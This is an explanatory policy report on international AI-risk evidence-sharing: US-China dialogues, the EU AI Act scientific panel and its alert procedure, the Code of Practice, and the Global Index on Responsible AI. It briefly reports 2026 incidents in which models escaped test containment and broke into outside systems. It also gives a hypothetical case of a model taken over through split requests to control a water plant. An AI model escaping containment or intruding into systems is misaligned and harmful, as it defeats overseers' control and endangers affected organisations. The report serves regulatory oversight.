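The better-known export controls, those on hardware, do not forbid anyone to discuss safety, but they make Chinese participants suspect that safety talks are also meant to restrict China. On 16 November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said that the H200, from Nvidia's second tier, was still the best AI chip China could buy under licence. MacCarthy and Schonander warn that Beijing would see any pressure to restrict its open models as a way to hold back Chinese companies, and they want to keep export controls and open-source policy out of the talks entirely.

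Other controls limit the sharing of knowledge. American export rules generally exempt research that scientists have published or intend to publish. But an engineer's private explanation of controlled technology to a Chinese colleague can count as an export, even when both are in California. American scientists with federal grants must also disclose their foreign positions and funding. Since 2023, China's revised counter-espionage law has covered documents and data related to national security. This category is so broad that a careful researcher may hesitate to bring unpublished test results to a meeting abroad.

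These rules favour the joint statements, glossaries and published lists of research problems that dialogues already produce, because these are legally safe for everyone involved. The most informative material, such as the record of a failed test on an unreleased model, is the hardest to share.

### Leaks, cover and open channels

Critics of talks with China come from both American parties. Semafor found that some consider a channel useful but distrust China, while others expect talks to backfire.

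One risk is that Chinese participants might learn how American laboratories test and control their models. Better control makes a model more useful to whoever owns it, including an army. This risk seems small in think-tank dialogues, because former officials and professors of international relations rarely know training methods. It is greater in technical exchanges such as Singapore's, where company researchers meet. But these researchers also meet at ordinary scientific conferences, and the Singapore exchange produced a public document. The risk would grow considerably if governments began to exchange detailed test procedures, as Bessent has proposed.

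The other objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that talks provide cover. A government can cite a dialogue as proof of responsibility while it races ahead, and a company can praise a consensus it does not follow. The White House announced a dialogue on risks in September, and around the same time Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. China could just as easily use friendly talks to argue against chip controls, though this has not worked so far, since Washington tightened those controls in the same week that the presidents met.

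Defenders reply that unofficial contact survives when official contact stops, and the record supports this claim. No official round devoted to AI took place in the 28 months between the failed Geneva meeting of May 2024 and the talks of September 2026. The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began before that gap and continued through it. When the governments returned to the subject, people on both sides already knew one another and had three reports on terms to offer them.

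It is unknown whether the governments used any of this work. Hass had urged them to align their agendas before they met, and in September they reached a joint result, which they had not done in 2024. The incident channel resembles a proposal Xiao had published a few months earlier, but hotlines between rivals are an old idea, and officials could easily have thought of one without a think tank. A published definition of an incident would be better evidence that the expert work had been useful, and it would not require either country to give up any technology.

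## Independent experts in European Union AI regulation

Under the European Union's AI Act, a panel of independent researchers can send the European Commission, the EU's executive, a formal warning about a general-purpose AI model. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, must then decide within two weeks whether to act, whereas governments can ignore what researchers tell them in a dialogue. The office can demand documents, test the model or ultimately have it taken off the European market. Independent experts also wrote the code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed to show that they comply with the Act.

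### Sixty experts, chosen partly by nationality

Under *Article 68* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the EU panel helps the AI Office develop tests, advises it on which models pose a "systemic risk" and warns it about such risks. A systemic risk comes specifically from the most capable general-purpose models and could do serious harm across the EU, for instance to public health, security or fundamental rights. National authorities can also ask for the panel's help, which matters most to small countries whose officials could not test a model themselves.

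The detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025):

- **Size and term.** The panel has at most 60 members, who serve for two years and can serve again.
- **Nationality.** Each EU country, and each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, gets between one and three members if suitable candidates apply. Nationals of these 30 countries must hold at least four fifths of the seats.
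- **Independence.** Members may not work for an AI provider, or have a contract with one, in a way that could affect their independence. They declare their interests, including relevant ones of close relatives, and the Commission publishes the declarations.
- **Pay.** The Commission pays members who lead or contribute to a task that the AI Office has requested. Members who prepare a warning on their own initiative get only their expenses.

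The quotas were controversial. Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, doubted that countries as small as Malta or Cyprus would each have an expert on the most advanced AI. Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, wanted panel members who had tested such models from outside the companies that make them, including some in their 20s and 30s. He was less worried about ties to industry, as long as enough members had none.

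The European Commission opened applications in June 2025 and named the 60 members on 1 June 2026, two months before its enforcement powers began. They include nationals of all 27 EU member states and 11 people from other countries, one fewer than the rules allow. Among those 11 are two Americans, two Canadians, two Britons and one Chinese researcher. Several members have the background that Zenner asked for. For example, Marius Hobbhahn founded Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

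The panel's quotas cover members' nationality but not where they work. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is Irish but works at the University of Cambridge. According to the university, the panel included three current and two former members of a single research centre. Bengio, who leads both international assessments, is also a member.

The independence rule is stricter than the UN panel's, since it would exclude the four UN members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. The public declarations also meet what Tucker and colleagues demanded of the UN. But applying the rule requires judgement, because a contract with a developer disqualifies an expert only if it could affect their independence.

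### Grounds for a qualified alert

Under *Article 90* of the Act, the panel may send a formal warning, called a "qualified alert", if it has "reason to suspect" either of two things.

One ground for an alert from the panel is that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level". A general worry that models are getting better at hacking would not be enough. The panel has to name the provider's point of contact, describe the facts and give its reasons. It does not have to prove that the risk is real, which outsiders could rarely do. According to the European Commission's text of *Recital 163*, part of the AI Act's preamble, alerts are meant to prompt follow-ups such as investigations.

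The panel can also send an alert if it suspects that a model meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk, which brings extra duties for the provider. The Act presumes that a model meets them if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Researchers can estimate this number with a common rule of thumb:

training calculations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

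Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ calculations, which is above the threshold. The estimate is easiest for open-weight models because anyone can count their parameters, but developers do not always disclose how much data they used.

### How an alert moves through the system

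1. Any member can start preparing an alert at any time. If the evidence is not public, the panel can ask the Commission to demand it from the provider. A rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, makes the request, and at least a third of the panel (20 of 60 members) must support it. The rapporteur has to explain why the task is impossible without the information. The AI Office can refuse, for instance to protect trade secrets.
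2. The panel votes. An alert needs a majority of all members, which is 31 of 60, so members who do not vote have the same effect as members who vote against.
3. The panel sends the alert and its evidence through a secure interface.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. It can ask for more information, in which case the two weeks run from the day the alert is complete.
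5. The AI Office either closes the alert or informs the AI Board, where the member states have their representatives, and takes action. If it acts, a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel advise the Commission.

When the AI Office turns down a request for information, it must tell the panel why. The regulation does not require it to tell the panel why it closed an alert, although closing an alert is more serious.

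The Commission's texts of *Article 91*, *Article 92* and *Article 93* set out what can follow.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information | Demand the provider's documentation and other information | It needs the information to check compliance, or the panel needs it for a task |
| Evaluation | Test the model or appoint experts to do so, with access to the source code if necessary | The AI Office has consulted the Board, and either the provider's information is insufficient or there is a systemic risk to investigate |
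| Corrective measures | Require the provider to comply or to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The measure is "necessary and appropriate". To require a provider to reduce a risk, the Commission also needs an evaluation that raised serious concern |

Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

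### An invented example

In this hypothetical case, a university laboratory in Porto tests Model X, which an American company sells in the EU. The AI Office already classifies the model as having systemic risk.

1. The laboratory finds that Model X will take over a simulated water plant if the user splits the request into harmless-looking pieces. It succeeds in 14 of 20 attempts, or 70%. With so few attempts the margin of error is about 20 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 90%.
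2. The laboratory sends its logs to a member of the EU panel. She repeats the test and finds that water companies in nine member states use the same control software. She can now argue that the risk exists at Union level.
3. The panel votes. Thirty-four members are in favour, 6 are against and 20 do not reply, so the alert passes. With 29 in favour and nobody against, it would have failed.
4. The AI Office receives the alert on 1 March, asks for some missing logs on 5 March and gets them on 9 March. It now has until 23 March to decide.
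5. The AI Office informs the Board and demands the company's own test results. The company replies that its filters stop such attacks.
6. The AI Office consults the Board and appoints two panel members to evaluate the model. In 200 attempts they succeed 120 times. This is 60%, with a margin of only 7 points, and it shows that the filters do not work.
7. In talks with the AI Office, the company offers to block the method and to give only verified security firms access to the model's hacking abilities. The Commission makes this promise legally binding and ends the case.

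If the company had offered nothing, the Commission could have ordered it to reduce the risk or restricted sales of Model X. Only the AI Office's first decision has a fixed deadline, so the whole case could take months, and customers could keep using the model during that time. In an emergency, the Commission might be able to move faster, because Article 93 does not expressly require an evaluation before a withdrawal.

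### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over general-purpose AI took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevented model theft and how much access they gave outside evaluators. More than 30 companies had to explain how they complied with copyright rules.

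The panel became involved after models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside organisations' systems. It held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October, then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to the two companies. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the requests covered every case in which a model had escaped containment, any effects in the EU, and what the companies had changed since. This is direct evidence that the panel's members have influenced what a regulator asks, though nobody has said which questions were theirs.

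They did this without a public alert, and neither the panel nor the Commission had announced one by early December 2026. The panel had also published no opinions, and its web page did not include the rules of procedure that the regulation requires it to make public. The panel may have issued a confidential alert, since the regulation does not clearly require alerts to be public. But an alert about these incidents would have achieved little, because they were already in the news. Alerts are more likely to matter when researchers notice a danger that the AI Office has missed.

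The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November. Its members discussed the scope of their first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control.

After the incidents, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The Act applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and a model under test may not be on any market yet. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, says the Act covers "the whole life cycle" of these models, according to The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026). If a court disagreed, the panel could still send an alert about an unreleased model, but the AI Office might have no power to follow it up.

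The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law meant to simplify the rules. The Commission's updated text marks no changes in Articles 91 to 93, and in November the Commission still described alerts as part of the panel's work. But the amendments may give the panel more work. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, the AI Office is now the only supervisor of some high-risk systems, whose providers must report serious incidents directly to it.

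### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The Act describes the duties of general-purpose AI providers only briefly. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, explains in detail how a company can meet them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Companies do not have to sign it, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply.

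The AI Office organised the drafting of the Code and left the writing to 13 independent chairs and vice-chairs, most of them academics. Bengio led the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament who works at Stanford, led the one on companies' internal governance. About a thousand participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments could comment on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. Zenner thought the Code owed much of its adoption to the vice-chairs, who had practical experience and put in "countless hours".

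One of the most disputed passages was the list of systemic risks that companies must assess.

| Version | Large-scale discrimination |
|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | On the main list, together with cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and manipulation |
| Third draft, March 2025 | On a separate list of risks that companies could consider |
| Final Code, July 2025 | Not among the four risks that companies must always assess, but they must consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks |

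Civil society groups objected that the third draft of the Code made protecting fundamental rights optional, and several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act agreed. The press freedom group Reporters Without Borders left the process because the Code did little to protect access to reliable information.

The chairs had to work within the Act's definition, under which a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. A company can build a biased hiring tool with a fairly weak model, so discrimination fits this definition less well than help with building a biological weapon does. But the definition also mentions fundamental rights, which supported the critics' position. The final version is a compromise that leaves companies to decide whether a risk to rights is systemic.

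Industry groups had the opposite complaint, that the Code demanded more than the Act. They particularly disliked the requirement that outside experts evaluate the riskiest models. The chairs kept it because companies would otherwise be the only judges of their own products, but the final Code has exceptions. A company can do without outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already known to be safe enough, or if it has searched and found nobody qualified. The second exception could become a loophole until someone settles who is qualified. The AI Office held a workshop on that question and published the results in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

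Despite the concessions, Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against business lobbying, complained that the large developers had better access to the chairs than other participants. Some extra contact was probably unavoidable, because only the developers knew whether a given measure would work inside their companies, but it also gave them more chances to argue for weaker rules.

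Experts still influence what the Code means in practice. One of its measures requires companies to allocate four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this measure using EU law and good practice from other safety-critical industries, and turns it into a checklist. Companies that want to avoid trouble will probably follow the checklist, even though it is not law.

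Four of the 13 people who led the drafting of the Code (Bengio, Markus Anderljung, Céline Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald) now sit on the EU panel. They know especially well what the Code was supposed to achieve, but they may be slow to notice its faults.

### Part-time experts and confidential evidence

Most panel members do this work alongside university jobs. Rerunning another laboratory's tests, checking the results and persuading 30 colleagues could take weeks, and members are paid for that time only if the AI Office requested the work. The Commission has also hired outside specialists, including METR, to help it recognise signs that a model could evade human control, The Irish Times (2026) reported. These paid specialists may do most of the detailed technical work.

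The panel also relies on the body it is supposed to warn. The AI Office and the Commission's Joint Research Centre provide its secretariat, which must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. The Commission chooses the members, pays them and can dismiss them if they break the rules. In Guston's terms, the panel is accountable to the political side and has no comparable duty to a scientific body. Members still have some independence because of their reputations and their right to start an alert without permission.

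Access to evidence is a bigger problem. In an open letter to EU leaders, several research and advocacy groups said that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They want the EU to be able to check such claims, including those about computing power and test results. The panel can hold public hearings to gather evidence, and company employees can use the AI Office's new whistleblower tool, but their reports go to the AI Office first. Researchers are therefore best placed to notice dangers in models that anyone can buy or download. The incidents of 2026 happened in the companies' own tests, and outsiders could not see them until the companies disclosed them.

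If the Commission obtains confidential information for the panel, only the rapporteur and the contributors may see it. A task normally has two contributors, so an alert that depended on this information would need the votes of at least 28 members who had not seen it. Those members would have to trust the three colleagues who had, much as readers of METR's report on Anthropic have to trust METR.

Confidentiality also limits what other countries can learn. Bengio could read a company's internal test results as a member of the EU panel, but he could not use them in the Safety Report or share them with the UN panel. The Commission must publish the panel's opinions, except where they would reveal trade secrets, confidential business information or the EU's strategic interests. A regulator in Brazil or Kenya, where people may use the same model, would have only the public version.

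## Networks that collect data country by country

Regulators in Brazil and Kenya cannot call on the EU panel, so they depend mainly on their own countries' laws and institutions to deal with AI risks. The 2026 edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI compares such laws and institutions in 135 countries. In each country, a local researcher fills in the same questionnaire, and a central team turns the answers into a score out of 100. The index covers places that news-based records largely miss, including 39 African countries.

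### Who runs the index

Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), which funds research in developing countries, launched the project with the Canadian foreign ministry in December 2022, according to Global Affairs Canada's *Working with researchers to build a global index on responsible AI*. The South African think tank Research ICT Africa led it at first. Another South African think tank, the Global Center on AI Governance, published the first edition of the index in June 2024 and the second in July 2026.

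Regional hubs are research groups that each look after several countries and work between the Center and the country researchers. The first edition had 16 of them, according to IDFI's *Global Index on Responsible AI and Georgia’s Results* (2024). IDFI, a Georgian institute that works on freedom of information, was the hub for 12 countries in Eastern Europe and Central Asia. It listed a hub's duties as commenting on the methods, recruiting, training and supervising researchers, helping to review their answers, and writing a regional analysis.

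For the second edition, the Center recruited researchers through an open call that drew over 1,000 applicants, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026). Applicants had to know their country's AI policy, speak one of its official languages and have no conflict of interest. *Join the Global Index on Responsible AI as a Country Researcher* (Ogar, 2025) listed pay of $1,000 to $3,000 per researcher for 60 to 80 hours of work, depending on the amount of evidence and the local cost of living. That comes to between $12.50 and $50 an hour. Another listing, *Country Researcher* (2025), gave the same amounts as monthly pay.

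In *Invitation to Collaborate*, Adeleke (2025), the Center's executive director, asked institutions in Europe and North America to collect data without pay because the Center was reserving its money for "Majority World countries and underrepresented regions".

### What the researchers document

The first edition divided responsible AI into 19 topics, such as children's rights, public procurement, and the safety and reliability of AI systems. Adams, Adeleke and colleagues (2024), in *Global Index on Responsible AI 2024*, describe three kinds of evidence that researchers collected on each topic:

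- government frameworks, meaning national laws, regulations, policies, strategies and guidelines;
- government actions, which put a framework into practice or address the topic without one;
- the work of universities, civil society groups and companies.

There were 98 questions per topic, or 1,862 in all, and the evidence had to date from November 2021 to November 2023.

The hubs checked the answers first. LIRNEasia, a think tank in Sri Lanka, supervised researchers in 15 countries and approved or rejected each questionnaire against a set of guidelines. Other reviewers then commented on the approved questionnaires, and LIRNEasia helped the researchers respond, according to its *The Global Index on Responsible AI* (2024).

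In these checks, a reviewer in another country can notice a broken link or a misread definition, but probably not that the researcher missed a ministry's guideline in a language the reviewer can't read. Time was also short in the second edition. The 135 researchers produced more than 68,000 data points, about 500 each, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*. At 60 to 80 hours per country, that leaves seven to ten minutes for each data point. The Center's annual report gives a total of over 100,000, which would leave even less. Many entries are probably just a date or a yes or no, but judging whether a government has carried out a policy takes longer than ten minutes.

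### Working out Georgia's score

In the first edition, the Center calculated a country's score in four steps.

1. It scored each topic separately for each of the three kinds of evidence, on a scale from 0 to 100.
2. It averaged the topic scores, which gave one score for frameworks, one for government actions and one for non-state work.
3. It adjusted these three scores with a coefficient for conditions in the country, such as the rule of law, corruption and freedom of expression. The data came from the World Bank and Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political freedom.
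4. It combined the adjusted scores into a weighted average.

IDFI published Georgia's adjusted scores, so the last step is easy to reproduce.

| Kind of evidence | Adjusted score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government frameworks | 28.30 | 40% | 11.32 |
| Government actions | 7.93 | 40% | 3.17 |
| Non-state work | 16.69 | 20% | 3.34 |
| **Total** | | | **17.83** |

The weights in the table are inferred from the published scores. They are the only combination of multiples of ten that produces Georgia's official total of 17.83.

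Georgia had no national AI strategy. Much of its credit for frameworks came from an order by the head of the central bank on managing the risks of statistical and AI models. The order touched on five of the nine governance topics but applied only to banking and finance. Georgia's data protection law also counted because it lets people contest automated decisions, although it never mentions AI. A country can therefore earn points on several topics from a narrow or general rule. Georgia's score of 17.83 still placed it 60th out of 138 countries, so more than half scored no higher.

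The third step is open to dispute. If two governments passed identical AI laws, the one with weaker courts would get a lower score. This is reasonable, since a right to compensation does little if no court will enforce it. But the ranking therefore partly repeats older rankings of how well countries are governed, and a country's score could fall after a coup even if its AI policy stayed the same.

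### Results in 2024 and 2026

In the first edition, 39% of the countries had a national AI strategy, but most of these were not enforceable. Adams and colleagues found frameworks for assessing the impact of AI systems in 43 countries, for redress in 35 and for government purchases of AI in 24. Countries scored highest on international cooperation, mainly because they could cite their adoption of UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. All 193 member states had adopted it, so readers could learn little about any one government from a good score on this topic. The Netherlands came first overall, ahead of Germany and Ireland, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *AI Governance Fails to Deliver* (2024).

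The second edition covers November 2023 to September 2025. The Center rearranged the topics and began to distinguish the existence of a framework from evidence that anyone had put it into practice. Such evidence existed in 55% of cases worldwide and 45% in the global South. Countries scored about 35 out of 100 on average, and Norway scored highest with 74.66.

| | Global North | Global South |
|---|---|---|
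| Average score, 2026 | 55 | 27 |
| Topics covered by frameworks, first edition | 8.2 | 2.5 |
| Topics covered by frameworks, second edition | 11.1 | 4.7 |
| Share of framework cases that are non-binding | 42% | 78% |

The gap in coverage between the North and the South widened from 5.7 topics to 6.4. The Global Center on AI Governance stressed that coverage had grown by 88% in the South and 35% in the North, but Southern countries started from a very low base.

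Governments did better at regulating others' use of AI than at disclosing their own. About 58% of countries had a framework on transparency, but only 18% required public bodies to disclose the algorithmic systems they use. Frameworks on labour protection were also less common than those on retraining, with 39 countries having the former and 72 the latter.

### Preparedness is different from harm

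The index measures how far governments have prepared for AI risks but does not count people harmed. A country with a low score may have few AI harms because it uses little AI. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the first edition did not assess the quality of the laws, the conduct of AI companies or whether AI systems in use met responsible standards. *The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025) makes a similar criticism after comparing nine AI indexes, and adds that countries' scores depend on the self-reported data available.

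The new evidence on implementation helps somewhat, because an oversight body with a budget is a better sign than a strategy document. But the body's staff could still overlook a faulty welfare algorithm for years.

Singapore led or helped to lead all three of the Network's joint test exercises, yet it scored 45.21 on the index in 2026, behind Kyrgyzstan's 51.64. The gap probably doesn't mean that Kyrgyz officials are better able to find a dangerous flaw in a model. The index gives weight to rights, labour, inclusion and public services, and a government can do well on those without having tested a model.

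The index found credible evidence that governments had misused AI in 35 countries, which is the closest it comes to recording harm. The count is probably too low, because such evidence usually comes from journalists and activists, who have the most trouble working where misuse is most likely.

### Looser networks

Other networks of research institutes have no common questionnaire. FARI, a Brussels institute run by two universities, and the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Berlin launched the Public Interest AI Network on 18 November 2025. *Belgium leads launch of global network for AI in the public interest* (Jousset, 2025) listed members in Germany, Brazil, Canada, the United States, Chile and Japan, among them Mila and the University of São Paulo. The members planned to exchange methods through calls and workshops, apply for funding together and agree on a shared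 agenda. The launch announcement did not mention any joint dataset or report. A network like this can start quickly because its members don't have to agree on definitions first, but a government has nothing to compare until they produce something together.

Regional groups differ in how much they have produced. The African Centre for Technology Studies contributed to monitoring by helping to review the 2026 Safety Report. The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which 15 organisations launched in India in February 2026, plans to gather evidence on AI harms through community-led assessments.

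In 2025 the Global Center on AI Governance released a paper on an African agenda for AI safety, with a five-part plan, and then set up the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security with the University of Cape Town. The Hub's researchers are working with community organisations on registers that would record AI harms to women and girls, which the index does not cover.

The Global Center on AI Governance also added questions about AI to a national survey in South Africa, based on 3,095 interviews. The Center reported that about two thirds of South Africans had a very limited grasp of what "AI" means. Such low awareness probably also keeps African cases out of the incident records.

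### How the results reach governments

The index's supporters most often point to Colombia and Kenya. Adeleke wrote that the first edition had informed both countries' national AI strategies, and *Global Index on Responsible AI (GIRAI)*, from the East-West Management Institute (EWMI), makes much the same claim about their AI policies. EWMI is a partner in the project, so both accounts come from people who run the index. Neither identifies a passage in a strategy or an official who used the data. The Center also counts citations, including some by the governments of Australia and New Zealand, but a citation shows only that someone in government knew of the index.

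The Center has more direct contact with officials through the Africa-Asia AI Policymaker Network, for which it provides the secretariat. The network's members include policymakers from Rwanda, South Africa, Ghana, Kenya, Uganda, Indonesia and India. They held a closed meeting on AI infrastructure, regulation and safety at the Delhi summit in February 2026, and the Center later published a discussion document.

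Chile's National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) produces the Latin American AI Index with the UN's economic commission for the region, an intergovernmental body that also helps to publish it. The index scores 19 countries on research, adoption, governance and the conditions for using AI. The commission's involvement gives its member governments an official connection to the findings, although they don't have to act on them. The global index has no such connection to governments.

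### Who sets the questions, and who pays

One objection to such networks is that local researchers supply the data while others choose the questions. The Center can reply that an African institution leads the index and that people from the regions helped shape it. IDFI helped refine and test the first method, which the project piloted in ten countries, according to the Paris Peace Forum. Regional experts advised on the second edition, and civil society groups that work on digital rights checked the new framework.

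This reply is convincing for the hubs but less so for the country researchers, whom the Center hired only after the framework was final. The indicators also derive largely from UNESCO's recommendation and the AI principles of the OECD, most of whose members are rich. The 2024 report lists seven people as authors and the country researchers in the acknowledgements. Still, the Center releases the evidence as open data, so a local institute can use it to answer its own questions, much as IDFI did when it analysed Georgia's results.

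Some dependence on global standards is hard to avoid, because scores are comparable only if everyone answers the same questions. The Center could give country researchers more influence by letting each region add a few questions of its own that do not count towards the global score.

The money comes mostly from abroad and for one project at a time. IDRC and USAID, the American aid agency, paid for the first edition. The American government dismantled USAID in 2025, and the Center lists IDRC, the Canadian and British governments and a Latin American development bank as funders of the second edition. Adams and colleagues had planned a new edition every year until 2030, but the second took two years. The Center redesigned the questionnaire in that time, so money may not have been the main cause of the delay.

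Short contracts also mean that nobody has to keep a country's file up to date between editions. Researchers collected the evidence for the second edition between October and December 2025, so the newest material was at least six months old when the edition came out in July 2026. IDRC and the British foreign ministry also fund the Center's African observatory and the new Hub, so a cut by either would hurt all three projects.

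The index's independence is also open to question because it ranks Britain and Canada, whose governments help pay for it. The Center has also worked with Google on cloud policy and with Meta on AI governance, and both companies have a stake in the rules that raise a country's score. There is no sign that any of these governments or companies influenced a score, and the open data should make this easier for outsiders to check.

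Unequal access to models is harder for these networks to overcome. Country researchers work mainly from public documents, so they don't need developers' permission, which is a large part of why the method works in 135 countries. But a researcher in Accra who finds a law requiring safe AI cannot use this method to check whether a chatbot sold there complies. Kenya is the only African country in the Network's joint tests. The Hub in Cape Town plans hands-on training, which could prepare more African researchers to test at least the open-weight models.

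## How the arrangements compare and whether they change policy

The eight arrangements for sharing evidence about AI risks across borders differ in who pays, who decides the final text, and what the researchers have to work with.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who decides the text | Evidence used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report | Mainly the British government, with Mila | The chair and the writers | Published research |
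| UN panel | Germany, Japan, Spain and a private fund | The 40 members, by broad consensus | Published research, test data, company documents |
| AI Incident Database | Donors | Its editors | News, court filings, papers, social media posts |
| OECD monitor | OECD member states and a charity | AI models that apply the OECD's definitions | News articles in English |
| The Network | Its member governments | The ten members together | Their own joint tests |
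| Dialogues | Foundations, companies, host institutes, some governments | Organisers and participants | Expert judgement, published research |
| EU panel | The European Commission | The panel, with 31 of 60 votes for an alert | Research, tests, company information that the Commission obtains |
| Global Index on Responsible AI | Canada, Britain and a development bank | The Global Center on AI Governance | Laws, policies and other public documents |

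They also differ in how much outsiders can see and in how findings reach governments.

| Arrangement | Published | Withheld or missing | Policy channel | If a major government stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Report | Full report and Key Updates | Who endorses which sentence | Commissioned, through the AI summits | The United States left its name off in 2026, and the report came out anyway |
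| UN panel | Yearly report, with briefs to follow | Members' interests, donors' terms, internal disagreements | Commissioned, through the Global Dialogue | The United States voted against it, but two Americans serve |
| AI Incident Database | Everything on file | Companies' own incident records | Informal, and through standards bodies | Little changes |
| OECD monitor | Records and trends | Companies' own incident records | The OECD's committees of officials | The software still collects news about that country |
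| The Network | Methods, scores, guidance | Names of some models, dangerous questions, tests of unreleased models | Direct, since members work for governments | A Chinese state institute has started its own initiative |
| Dialogues | Statements, glossaries, unattributed summaries | Who said what | Informal | Experts can keep meeting when officials do not |
| EU panel | Opinions (none yet), declarations of interest | Company secrets, possibly alerts | Statutory | Companies from that country must still follow the AI Act in the EU |
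| Global Index | Scores and the evidence for them | Anything inside companies | Informal, through a network of policymakers | Researchers score the country from public documents |

A reluctant government can most easily ignore the arrangements it is least able to obstruct. Anyone can file an incident report or score a country's AI laws without permission from Washington or Beijing, but no official has to read the result. The AI Office, by contrast, has two weeks to respond to an alert from the EU panel. However, hardly any outsiders can check an alert that draws on confidential company data.

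### Four grades of evidence

A channel to government does not prove that anything useful passes through it. Claims of influence rest on evidence of very different strength:

- Citation: a policy document mentions the work. Australia's industry department, for example, has a web page that summarises the 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues. Someone in the department knows the report, but no decision need have changed.
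- Adoption: a policy document takes over a definition, a threshold or a phrase. The claim that Chinese AI law now uses the Safety Report's three categories of risk would be an example if anyone had identified the law.
- Testimony: officials say that the work mattered. The Global Index's supposed effect on the AI strategies of Colombia and Kenya does not qualify, because the people who report it help to run the index.
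- Counterfactual evidence: there are grounds to think the policy would have been different without the work. Nobody can observe this directly. Researchers have to compare drafts from before and after the finding, look at similar governments that acted differently, and check whether something else explains the change.

A policy can draw heavily on research without citing it. According to *SDG research in policy*, an analysis of documents on the UN's development goals, governments and legislatures cite scholarly work less often than universities and think tanks do, and more of their documents cite nothing.

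A footnote citing research in a policy document doesn't show how the research was used. In a review of earlier studies, Bornmann, Haunschild and colleagues (2022), in *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?*, list three uses. Instrumental use feeds directly into a decision, conceptual use slowly changes how officials think, and symbolic use means picking findings to support a political argument.

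### What happened to climate research

To measure uptake, Bornmann and colleagues searched Overton, a database of documents written mainly by or for policymakers. They found 10,846 documents on climate change among almost 800,000 and followed the links from these to scientific papers. The study covers climate research in general and does not isolate the IPCC's reports.

Policy documents cite very little research. An earlier study by some of the same researchers found that they cited only 1.2% of 191,276 climate papers, which was still more than twice the rate for papers in all fields (below 0.5%). Policy documents cited review papers more often than ordinary articles, which is encouraging for anyone who writes scientific assessments. But the percentages depend heavily on the source. Policy documents in the Overton database cited nearly 5% of the papers in a large research database, while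 a count with another tool found 1.12%.

Governments also published a smaller share of the climate documents than of policy documents in general, while think tanks and intergovernmental organisations published a larger share. Much of the recorded "policy uptake" therefore consists of advisers citing other advisers. Overton leaves out mainland China, so the same method would miss a large part of AI policy.

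It is also hard to tell cause from effect. The number of climate policy documents peaked around major diplomatic decisions, so a burst of citations may follow a political decision instead of leading to it. Hughes gives examples of both in *Understanding lessons from the IPCC to inform AMR panel*. IPCC reports identified carbon dioxide and methane as gases that needed collective targets, and negotiators took them up. But the goal of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees came out of the negotiations, and the IPCC assessed it afterwards. Governments can also influence the science they later cite. Crippa and Bayer (2026), in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, argue that shared nationality between a report's authors and a government can bias the text.

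Hughes relied on more than 40 interviews, a survey of authors and observation of IPCC and climate meetings, because counting cannot explain why one ministry uses a report and another doesn't. How much a country used the reports depended a good deal on one official, the "focal point" who links the IPCC to the government. Most focal points work in an environment or climate department or the weather service, and some have no staff to help them. The energetic ones organise seminars across government. Short headline statements also help, because officials can easily pass them to a minister.

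The same is probably true of AI. A country's nominee to the Safety Report's advisory panel may run a good research institute but have no access to the finance ministry.

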